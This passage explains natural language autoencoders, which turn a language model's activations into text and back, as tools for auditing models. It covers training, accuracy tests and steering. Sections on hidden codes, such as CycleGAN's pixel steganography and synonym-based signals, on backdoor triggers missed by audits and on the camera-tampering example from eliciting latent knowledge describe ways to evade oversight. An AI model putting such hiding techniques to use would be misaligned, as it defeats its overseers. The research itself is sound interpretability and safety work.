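The constant in step 2 has to be large, far above the length of an ordinary embedding. A good value is about the 75th percentile of the lengths of the target's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a large vector passes through the early layers mostly undisturbed until it reaches layers that can use it. This method of inserting an activation may not be the best one. Bauer and colleagues found that on Qwen3-8B it did significantly worse than the Activation Oracle formula in every run, though they didn't do a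 controlled comparison.

Training minimizes the average squared distance between the activation $h$ and its reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim E(\cdot\mid h)}\,\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is a description that the verbalizer $E$ writes for $h$, and $D$ is the reconstructor. The FVE is 1 minus the ratio of this loss to the activations' variance.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Its target for each description is the original activation, and calculus gives the change to each weight that would bring its output closer to that target.

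The verbalizer can't learn this way because it chooses words. A tiny change in its weights makes a word slightly more or less likely but doesn't turn it into a slightly different word, so there is no gradient to follow from the reconstruction back through the text. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by having the verbalizer write several descriptions and making the ones that score well more likely. The gradient for its weights $\phi$ is

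$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2\;\nabla_\phi \log E_\phi(z\mid h)\Big],$$

which requires only the score of each description and the verbalizer's own probability of writing it.

### Starting from summaries

Training is unstable if the verbalizer and the reconstructor start as plain copies of the target. The verbalizer has never received a layer-20 activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE went up, so the two copies can exchange information through text that people can't read.

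Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe each one. The verbalizer then learns to produce the description from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description.

Claude sees only the text, not the activation. The researchers prompt it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point and to list the four or five features most useful for predicting what comes next. In one example, a passage of Korean history stops in the middle of a title, at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's description mentions the formal style of a historical chronicle, the court intrigue and the need to finish the word "Joseon". These are sensible guesses about what the activation contains, but the researchers acknowledge that such guesses introduce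 unknown biases.

The descriptions keep Claude's style throughout the rest of training, partly because of a penalty for drifting away from it. As the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* explains, the reward is the negative logarithm of the squared error, so that the verbalizer maximizes roughly

$$-\log\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2 \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(E_\phi(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,E_0(\cdot\mid h)\big),$$

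where $E_0$ is the verbalizer as it was after the warm start and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the logarithm, cutting an error from 0.08 to 0.04 earns as much as cutting it from 0.8 to 0.4. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added it to deal with a few unusually long activations, which no longer matter now that every activation has length 1. In informal tests without it, training was slower, but the descriptions were better written and more coherent at the same FVE.

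### One training step in numbers

Suppose that activations have only two numbers and that the target model is processing "Whisk the eggs with the sugar, then add". Its activation at "add" is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The verbalizer generates four descriptions, as in the small replication *Exploring Generalization in NLAs*, and the reconstructor turns each into a vector. The numbers are invented, and the reward is the negative squared error, without the logarithm or the penalty.

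| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe, with an ingredient coming next | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | +1.33 |
| Instructions for a household task | (0, 1) | 0.40 | +0.08 |
| A list of foods | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.40 | +0.08 |
| A restaurant review | (1, 0) | 0.80 | −1.49 |

The advantage compares each reward with the others in its group. The average error is 0.42 and the standard deviation is about 0.255, so the first description's advantage is (0.42 − 0.08)/0.255 ≈ 1.33. The update makes the tokens of the first description more likely and those of the last less likely, and hardly changes the other two.

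At the same time, the reconstructor learns from all four pairs. For the last description, the gradient of the squared error with respect to its output is

$$2\,(\hat h - h) = 2\,(1 - 0.6,\; 0 - 0.8) = (0.8,\; -1.6).$$

Moving the output a tenth of that distance in the opposite direction gives (0.92, 0.16), and the error falls from 0.80 to about 0.51. A real training step moves the output indirectly, by changing the reconstructor's weights.

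If the average squared distance from activations to their mean were 0.70, an average error of 0.42 would give an FVE of 1 − 0.42/0.70 = 0.40. This step would raise the FVE in two ways. It would make the recipe description more common, which makes the text more accurate, and it would teach the reconstructor that "a restaurant review" can stand for a recipe, which raises the score without making the text more accurate.

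### The independent version

Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method, under the name Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learned of it while writing their paper. Chalnev's system also has a verbalizer and a reconstructor, a supervised warm start, reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. It works on the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, and its warm start replaces summaries with question answering and the prediction of nearby tokens.

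Its descriptions tend to get the structure of a text right but the details wrong. For example, when a passage had Alice giving away apples, the verbalizer wrote about Sarah and marbles. It also did badly on arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 =", mostly giving common numbers such as 5, 10 or 12. For problems of medium difficulty, a simple probe could read the first digit of the answer from the same activations, so they contained information that the description left out.

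Chalnev measured a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between activations and their reconstructions, but this isn't comparable to an FVE of 0.8. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos$, so a cosine of 0.8 gives 0.4. If the average squared distance to the mean were 0.5, the FVE would be only 0.2. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the NLA objective in terms of the cosine, which ranks descriptions in the same order as the squared distance and makes clear that the score ignores the original activation's length.

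### How much of the activation comes back

The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6 to 0.8. Other people have trained NLAs with similar results. The table includes the released Qwen2.5-7B version, which kitft documents in *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, and one that ceselder trained and describes in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*.

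| Target model | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models | 0.3–0.4 (typical) | 0.6–0.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | not given | 0.75 (on training data) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.53 | about 0.78 |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. If going from 100 to 1,000 steps adds 0.1, reaching the next 0.1 takes until step 10,000. Even if the trend continued, getting close to 1 this way would take an extremely large amount of compute.

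By the counting argument, scores like these look suspiciously high unless real activations are very predictable. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. Twelve tokens carry at most about 206 bits, which would allow an FVE of only 0.07 if the model's 4,096 dimensions varied equally and independently. Real activations must therefore be far more predictable than that, and a short text can score well without a private code.

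The same result makes the scores less impressive. A verbalizer could apparently achieve most of a typical FVE by inferring the last dozen words and quoting them, which would tell an auditor nothing new.

The score also doesn't show how much the missing 20% to 40% of the variance affects the model's predictions. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction and letting the model continue is one way to test this. EleutherAI cites a test of this kind on GPT-4 that used a sparse autoencoder with 16 million dictionary entries. The substitution hurt the model's predictions as much as training it with 90% less compute would have. Sparse autoencoders and NLAs make different errors, so the figure doesn't apply to NLAs, but it is a reason not to assume that the missing variance is noise.

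A higher FVE does not always go with a more useful description. Among the three Claude models, Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout training but the best results on four of five tests of what the descriptions reveal. Within a single training run, test results did improve as FVE rose, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, accuracy with the Opus descriptions rose from 83% to 86%.

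### What it costs

Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 576 chip-hours. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 H100-hours to train an Activation Oracle for the smaller Qwen3-8B, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for a model with 70 billion weights. An NLA is also specific to one model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training a new verbalizer for every fine-tuned copy of a model would take more resources than the audit, so auditors would like to reuse an existing one.

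Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at just one layer means generating 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, also rules out large-scale monitoring of a model during training for now.

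### Reading more than one layer

Bazzani and Mossing showed in November 2026 that describing a single layer can miss information. Their standard NLA describes layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. For six models with secret words, including "snow", "ship" and "moon", it revealed the word more reliably when given an activation from an early layer, although it had never trained on that layer. When they added a concept's direction to the residual stream at layer 12, its descriptions mentioned the concept more often for activations from layer 12 or 18 than for those from layer 24. Some information evidently fades, or changes into a form that is harder to describe, before layer 24.

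Their multilayer NLA receives 28 activations for the same token, one from each of layers 8 to 35. It did better than the standard NLA on the six secret words and on concepts added at layer 12, and about as well or better on the other tests. The reconstructor still returns only the activation from layer 24, so training rewards the verbalizer for mentioning something from another layer only if that helps to reconstruct layer 24. The researchers also tried two ways of having the reconstructor return five layers, but saw no clear benefit. Bauer and colleagues had similarly found that Activation Oracles improved when they received five neighbouring layers instead of one.

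Information can also be missing because it is in the activations of other tokens. Bazzani and Mossing added a small attention layer that combines the activations of all earlier tokens into one extra input. This helped the NLA date a passage of old prose but made little difference elsewhere. Giving the verbalizer the activations of 12 consecutive tokens directly had a similar effect, but the verbalizer then copied much more of the text. Its longest word-for-word quotation averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA.

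To reduce false statements, they had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each description with the original text and with several possible continuations, and score it from 1 to 9. A score $s$ changed the reward by

$$0.0213 \times \frac{s - 5}{4},$$

so a perfect description gained 0.0213 and the worst lost as much. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague. One text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The standard NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the supervised one mentioned only a "likely university setting". They therefore used the extra reward for just 50 iterations after the normal 500. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and a judge's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The NLA did become less sensitive to added concepts.

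Combining the extra layers, the attention layer and the short period of supervision gave better results than the standard NLA on most tests. Results hardly changed on two tests, one for whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer and one for the age of a blog's author. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about either.

They also tried to cover long transcripts with less compute by averaging the activations over a window of up to 256 tokens and describing the average. Whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread. Information about a secret word appears mostly at the start of the model's reply, so averaging dilutes it, and wider windows were always worse. When Qwen had invented a fact, signs of the invention appeared throughout the passage, so a wider window helped until it extended beyond the passage.

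The descriptions sometimes contain more than the model can report when asked directly. For English essays by writers with nine different native languages, Qwen3-8B usually identified the writer's native language more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the essays themselves. The same was true of authors' ages and the dates of old books, for almost all of the 32 ways of wording the question. This is good evidence that an NLA can bring out useful information, but weaker evidence that the activation already contained the finished answer, because the verbalizer is also a language model and may have worked some of it out.

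More training doesn't reliably make the descriptions more informative. Scores on every test rose sharply in the first 100 iterations, and those for secret words and added concepts kept rising for most of the run. But descriptions of how Qwen had solved mathematics problems got worse after the first 100 iterations, and so did the dating of old prose, even as reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing think the verbalizer may have been dropping information useful to an auditor to make room for information more useful to the reconstructor.

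## Whether accurate reconstruction shows that the text is true

Reconstruction can improve while the descriptions get worse because the error compares only the two ends of the round trip.

Suppose a verbalizer writes "French" when the target model's input is French and "German" when it is German, and the reconstructor returns the right activation for each word. If the verbalizer swapped the two words and the reconstructor swapped them back before producing the activation, the reconstructed activations would be exactly the same, but the text would be wrong every time.

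The same trick works for whole descriptions. Let $p$ be any one-to-one rearrangement of texts, which replaces each text with another and never gives two texts the same replacement. Build a new pair by applying $p$ after the verbalizer and undoing it before the reconstructor:

$$E'(s) = p(E(s)), \qquad D'(z) = D(p^{-1}(z))$$

$$D'(E'(s)) = D\big(p^{-1}(p(E(s)))\big) = D(E(s))$$

Both pairs return the same reconstruction for every activation, so they have the same error and the same FVE. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves this, and also proves that someone who reads the rearranged text in its ordinary sense does exactly as well as someone who reads the original text with a scrambled dictionary. If $p$ is random, the reader is no better off than with a description of something else.

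So even an FVE of 1 can't show by itself that a text is true. But it doesn't follow that trained NLAs write falsehoods, because other parts of the training could favour the ordinary meanings of words. Training starts from English summaries and penalizes drift from their style. An NLA is also built from language models that already use "French" in its ordinary sense, which should make plain English easier to learn than a scrambled code. Only experiments can show whether these influences are enough.

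### Dots on a grey roof

CycleGAN, an image system from 2017, shows that a round trip can succeed without a faithful translation. It trains one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn maps into photographs. The round trip has to return the original image, and further networks penalize any output that doesn't look like a real map or photograph.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. One new photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map generated from it showed the roof as plain grey, yet the photograph reconstructed from that map had all the dots in the right places.

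The map contained variations between pixels that were too faint for a person to see. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 damaged the reconstruction nearly as badly as much stronger noise did, and JPEG compression destroyed it. Smoother noise, which changes neighbouring pixels together, did little harm. Most of the information was therefore in the faint differences between neighbouring pixels, and the visible map contributed much less.

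Chu and colleagues point out that the map's visible content alone could not determine the original photograph, because many photographs with different roofs and trees correspond to the same map. *StegoGAN* (Wu, 2024) later used such hidden signals to stop image-translation models from adding false details when one kind of image shows things that the other doesn't.

NLAs have a similar problem, since the plain meaning of an English paragraph probably can't determine thousands of numbers exactly. The style penalty keeps the text looking like English, much as CycleGAN's extra networks keep its maps looking like maps. Words leave less room for hidden signals than pixels do, but a verbalizer that can choose between two synonyms at 30 places can still encode 30 bits without affecting the meaning.

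### Tests for a private code

Paraphrasing should destroy a code hidden in the choice of synonyms, just as JPEG compression destroyed the one hidden in pixels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their NLAs' descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated the descriptions into French before passing them to the reconstructor. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences or removing its contradictions lowered the FVE much more, but these changes also remove information, so the larger drop isn't clear evidence of a code.

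Another test is to give the text to a reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer and so can't have learned its private conventions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports such a test on the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The reconstructors had to use the descriptions to tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones, and the paper measures how much the descriptions helped on a scale where 100% is perfect. Qwen's descriptions helped Gemma's reconstructor as much as they helped Qwen's own. Gemma's descriptions helped its own reconstructor 12 points more than they helped Qwen's, which suggests some private conventions. But when the true accounts were paraphrased, Gemma's descriptions helped its own reconstructor 18 points less, and the paper has no explanation for this.

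These results make it unlikely that the NLAs rely heavily on a code in the choice or order of words. But paraphrasing can't detect a code made of false statements. In the example with the swapped languages, a translator would turn "German" into "allemand", and the reconstructor could still swap the languages back. An outside reconstructor should fail on such a code, unless both NLAs had learned the same code from similar warm starts.

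### An NLA that starts from false statements

In summer 2026, researchers directly tested whether training for reconstruction corrects false descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites the experiment as support for its argument. The researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, and their only change was that the descriptions Claude writes for the warm start had to be related to the text but completely false. For a passage about Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft originated in Portuguese fishing villages.

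After each NLA was trained, Claude Opus 4.8 checked the claims in the NLA's descriptions of 1,000 new texts. The researchers call a claim that fits the text "plausible" instead of "true", because nobody knows for certain what an activation represents.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
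| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start came to reconstruct almost as well as the normal NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA's claims less accurate while its FVE rose. In this experiment, an NLA could therefore score well without accurate text, and a rising score did not make its text more accurate.

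In another test, the researchers ended every warm-start description with an unrelated sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the body of the descriptions, for example through metaphors about its merchants. After 100 iterations, 9% of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 only 0.6% did.

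Reinforcement learning seems to be good at removing padding but bad at removing falsehoods, probably because a description can have at most 150 tokens. A sentence that is the same for every activation gives the reconstructor no information and takes up space that other words could use. A false statement can still help reconstruction if it changes with the activation in a regular way.

However, the high FVE may come mostly from a few correctly quoted words, and the false claims around them may contribute very little. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, usually in the last paragraph of the description. Earlier work had found that deleting this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two makes little difference. When the researchers trained an NLA on last paragraphs alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67. This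 fits Bazzani and Mossing's finding that the last 12 tokens of a text, without any description, are enough for an FVE of 0.64.

Alternatively, the false claims may follow a pattern that the reconstructor can decode. For a blog post about strength training, the NLA with the false start described a book about exercise, which is wrong but still informative. The experiment doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. The rates also depend on how the judge scores a claim that combines a correct quotation with a wrong prediction.

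The researchers used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the usual number. Even their normal NLA was far less accurate than the one Anthropic trained for Claude Opus 4.6, so the result may not hold for larger systems.

### How often the claims are right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions and compare them with the original texts. The texts supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people and things, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a real Korean chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

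This NLA's FVE was 0.61, compared with 0.70 for the small Qwen NLA whose claims were right 7.6% of the time. The two groups used different judges and texts, but this NLA's claims were much more accurate despite its lower FVE.

Even 64% isn't high enough to trust a whole description. If each of ten independent claims had a 64% chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be about 1%. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites a benchmark by Blank and colleagues in which nearly every NLA description contained at least one claim that the context contradicted.

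Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur. When they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. Recurrence is useful but imperfect evidence, because neighbouring activations have much in common and could easily lead the verbalizer to the same mistake.

The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training, though one would expect it to fall if reconstruction rewards true claims more. The effect of deleting a claim was also too noisy to show whether that particular claim was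 true.

Šekrst and Geld argue that this ordering doesn't show that reconstruction is sensitive to truth. A claim helps if its words bring the reconstruction closer to the original activation. True claims about a text usually do this best, related false claims less well, and unrelated ones hardly at all. The deleted claims were all about the text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing with it.

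An independent researcher used an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B to measure how much names, numbers and quotations contribute to reconstruction. About 90% of these details had no support in the original text. Replacing them with other details of the same kind still lowered the FVE by 0.22 on average, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.07. With one of Anthropic's released NLAs, the losses were 0.39 and 0.10.

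A replaced name can mislead the reconstructor, while a deleted one only leaves a gap, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the deletion result, though it seems to. Some of the loss must also come from replacing names that were right. Still, if nine in ten details are wrong and changing them makes reconstruction so much worse, wrong details probably carry information too. For example, when a text is about Mike, "James" may point the reconstructor towards a similar name.

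### Steering a model by editing the text

The best evidence that the words keep their ordinary meaning comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description and used the reconstructor to change the target model's behaviour.

They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any more, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times, and the model's next line did end in "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

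$$\Delta = D(\text{edited text}) - D(\text{original text})$$

They then added this difference to the original activation $h$ at the line break, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

At a steering strength of 0.5 or more, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently worked on the older Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the model's planning.

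The edit may only make the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it was planning. The researchers' other experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number, but Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the token at the end of the formula, averaged the resulting difference over five descriptions, and added it at that token. Odd answers became much more common than when they added a random vector. Every answer was still a number, so the edit didn't work by making the model more likely to write "penalty".

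This result is fragile, since small changes to the prompt also changed how often Opus gave even numbers, and the set-up didn't work through Anthropic's public interface. But steering can detect words used in the wrong sense, which the reconstruction error can't. For example, if someone corrected "German" to "French" in the output of the verbalizer that writes "German" for French text, its reconstructor would return the activation for German, and steering would push the model toward German instead of French. When steering has the effect expected from the edit, the reconstructor is using at least the edited words in their ordinary sense.

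This doesn't show that the original description was true. If the NLA had wrongly written "tiger" and someone had changed it to "mouse", the difference would probably still have pushed the model towards "mouse". The description named the rhyme before the model wrote it, which is better evidence of a plan. But the verbalizer is also a language model, and it could have guessed "rabbit" from signs of a carrot and a rhyme with "grab it".

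Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited activation in the reward experiment affects the model's choice, but doubt that this shows a belief about rewards. The added vector might instead work like a new instruction in the prompt or make the model more inclined towards odd numbers, either of which would produce the same result.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld think that descriptions mix statements that identify an activation with statements that explain what it does. In their example, a description connects an activation with words like "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" identifies the activation and may be all the reconstructor needs, so deleting the explanation about bad news might not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing that explanation with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social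 class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

They contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model seemed to work out "Texas" first and then "Austin". To test this, researchers suppressed the internal feature for Texas and added one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed to Sacramento. Reconstruction can't test an explanation this way because it doesn't involve comparing the explanation with what the model does.

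A poor description can still identify an activation, as an early result from Chalnev shows. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, descriptions from the system that turned Alice's apples into Sarah's marbles were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the round trip was working and didn't think it showed that the descriptions were good.

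The same paper treats NLAs as a case of emergent communication, in which agents develop shared signals when they have to cooperate. During training, the verbalizer succeeds if its partner can rebuild one activation. An auditor, however, has to decide between competing accounts of what the model is doing, and the training does not reward descriptions for ruling out false accounts.

To see whether this matters in practice, the paper tests the released NLAs on 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, then produced up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. A separate judge had to pick the true account using only the NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation. The score is the share of false accounts that rank below the true one, so guessing gives 0.5.

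Some false accounts are easy to spot without any evidence, so the judge also took the test with descriptions from the wrong conversations. For Qwen, it scored 0.563 with the wrong descriptions and 0.615 with the right ones. The right descriptions therefore closed only

$$\frac{0.615 - 0.563}{1 - 0.563} \approx 12\%$$

of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 26% for Gemma. A judge that read the conversation itself closed 99.7%. When the false accounts instead came from other conversations, the judge with Qwen's descriptions scored 0.857, so the descriptions were good at showing which conversation the activation came from.

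This test is demanding for a description of one activation, because the activation may not contain the detail that was changed. A linear probe applied directly to the activation did little better, closing 17% of the gap, so the low score isn't necessarily due to a flaw in the NLA.

In another experiment in the paper that deals with this problem, Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion. Sometimes the hint changed the model's answer, and sometimes it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The researcher told these cases apart by running the same questions without hints.

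A probe on the activation just before the answer could often tell the two cases apart. On two sets of questions, it scored 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.84 on questions from one set that Qwen also got wrong without a hint, where knowing the right answers doesn't help. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and no judge that read the descriptions closed more than 8% of the gap.

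Here the activation contained information that an auditor would want, but the NLA's descriptions did not include it. The probe results also count against Bazzani and Mossing's suggestion that activations may contain little information about whether a hint caused an answer, though the models and hints were different. The descriptions came from a single token, so those for other tokens might have mentioned the hint.

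### Which claims hold up

The critics are right that a good reconstruction score doesn't prove that a description is true, and the experiment with false statements shows that this is a practical problem in at least one small NLA. But the text isn't arbitrary. Descriptions still work after being translated into French, editing them can steer a model in the expected direction, and the largest NLA gets the theme right about two-thirds of the time.

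This supports Anthropic's advice to use the descriptions for themes and hypotheses, but it doesn't justify assuming that a name or quotation in them is accurate. Statements about why a model did something have the least support, because the published accuracy rates cover only claims about the input text. Anyone relying on such a statement needs separate evidence for it.

### Rewarding true statements

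If training for reconstruction doesn't reward true descriptions, researchers can add a reward that does. The independent researcher who replaced names and numbers also tried this. The usual reinforcement learning had raised the FVE from 0.19 to 0.41, but language-model judges preferred the new descriptions to the earlier ones only 54.5% of the time, close to chance.

The new reward included the share of names and numbers in a description that also appear in the original text. If a description mentions Jake and the number 17, and only Jake is in the text, the share is 0.5. Over 800 more training steps, the share rose from 0.12 to 0.42, while the FVE rose only from 0.413 to 0.419. The judges preferred the new descriptions 83.6% of the time.

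So this NLA could write much more accurate descriptions at the same FVE, but the original training did not reward it for doing so. The relabelling argument implies that such alternatives can exist, and training produced some here. The improvement may be partly superficial, because the reward counts only exact matches, so a verbalizer can raise its score by copying more of the text or mentioning fewer names. The experiment also covers only one model, with a lower FVE than most published NLAs.

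Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accurate claims in a short final phase of training. They told their judge to ignore claims it couldn't check, including any about the model's inner state, so these claims didn't affect the reward.

Both methods therefore improve the statements an auditor can already check by reading the text. Nobody seems to have measured whether a verbalizer trained this way becomes more careful in general or only where the reward applies.

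Šekrst and Geld propose a separate check for statements about what a model is doing. An auditor edits the statement and passes both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score gives the statement no support, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If it changes, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the statement implies. They also want every NLA to come with its error rate on checkable claims, as a minimum estimate of the error rate on the rest, though they admit that nothing guarantees the two rates are related.

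Their check is easy to run, but the tiger example shows that it could pass a false statement. A stronger test would remove from the activation whatever the original statement refers to, without replacing it. If the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit", it should then no longer produce that rhyme.

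## Contexts and networks outside the translator's training data

Any test of a translator covers only the activations or weights it was run on. Auditors often care more about untested ones, such as activations from the rare conversation in which a model deceives its user. They may also have to read a network that didn't exist when the translator's training ended.

New contexts and new networks are separate problems. For an NLA trained on web pages, a long coding session is a new context, even if the activations come from the NLA's own target model. Fine-tuning that model changes the activations that a familiar web page produces, so the network is new although the context isn't. Weights don't depend on the context, so a program that reads weights only has to work on new networks.

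### Agreeing in training and differing elsewhere

Suppose that a verbalizer for the nine-weight network learns from inputs between 0 and 10. It receives the hidden activations and writes sentences such as "the inputs are 6 apart". Another verbalizer writes the same sentences for distances up to 10, but for larger ones it writes "the inputs are equal". No training example separates the two, so neither the reconstruction error nor a person grading the sentences can favour the correct one. The same trick works for any translator $E$ and any set $T$ of training states:

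$$E'(s) = \begin{cases} E(s) & \text{if } s \text{ is in } T \\ \text{any text at all} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A text can be wrong everywhere despite perfect reconstruction, as the relabelling argument shows. A translator's sentences can also all be true for the contexts and networks in its training data and false for all others.

How much the error can grow depends on how different the new data is. Let $P$ be the distribution of training states and $Q$ the distribution of new ones, and suppose that the error $\ell(s)$ always lies between 0 and a maximum $M$. The total variation distance

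$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_s |P(s)-Q(s)|$$

is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \sum_s \big(Q(s)-P(s)\big)\,\ell(s) \;\le\; M\!\!\sum_{s:\,Q(s)>P(s)}\!\!\big(Q(s)-P(s)\big) = M\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The inequality holds because states that are less common in the new data can only lower the sum, and the error on each of the other states is at most the maximum. So the average error on new data can exceed the average error in training by at most the maximum error times the total variation distance.

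For example, suppose that a translator is trained only on web pages, gets 5% of them wrong, and is then used on a mixture of 70% web pages and 30% conversations. The distance is 0.3, so the new error rate is at most 35%. If the translator got every conversation wrong, the rate would be 0.7 × 5% + 30% = 33.5%, which is only slightly below the bound. For conversations alone, the distance is 1 and the bound is 105%, which doesn't rule out any error rate.

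A low average error also says little about rare events. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one context per billion, the probability that a million random training samples all lack it is

$$(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-0.001} \approx 0.999.$$

It would take about 3 billion samples to have a 95% chance of including the trigger. Being wrong about every context with the trigger would also add at most one billionth of the maximum error to the translator's average error. But an attacker can use the trigger every time. The attacker's inputs then hardly overlap with the training data, so the distance between the two distributions is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

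### What the model knows and what people would believe

Gradient descent probably won't learn an exception as arbitrary as "the inputs are equal". A more worrying possibility is that two natural rules fit the same training data. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system uses a model to predict what a camera will show after each possible plan, then picks the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans may look good only because they involve tampering with the camera.

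To predict the video correctly, the model must represent the tampering in some way. The researchers therefore want to add a reporter, a translator that uses the model's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can provide training answers only when they are sure of what happened.

One possible reporter is a direct translator, which finds the model's own representation of the diamond and puts it into words. Another is a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

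| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a fake picture | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

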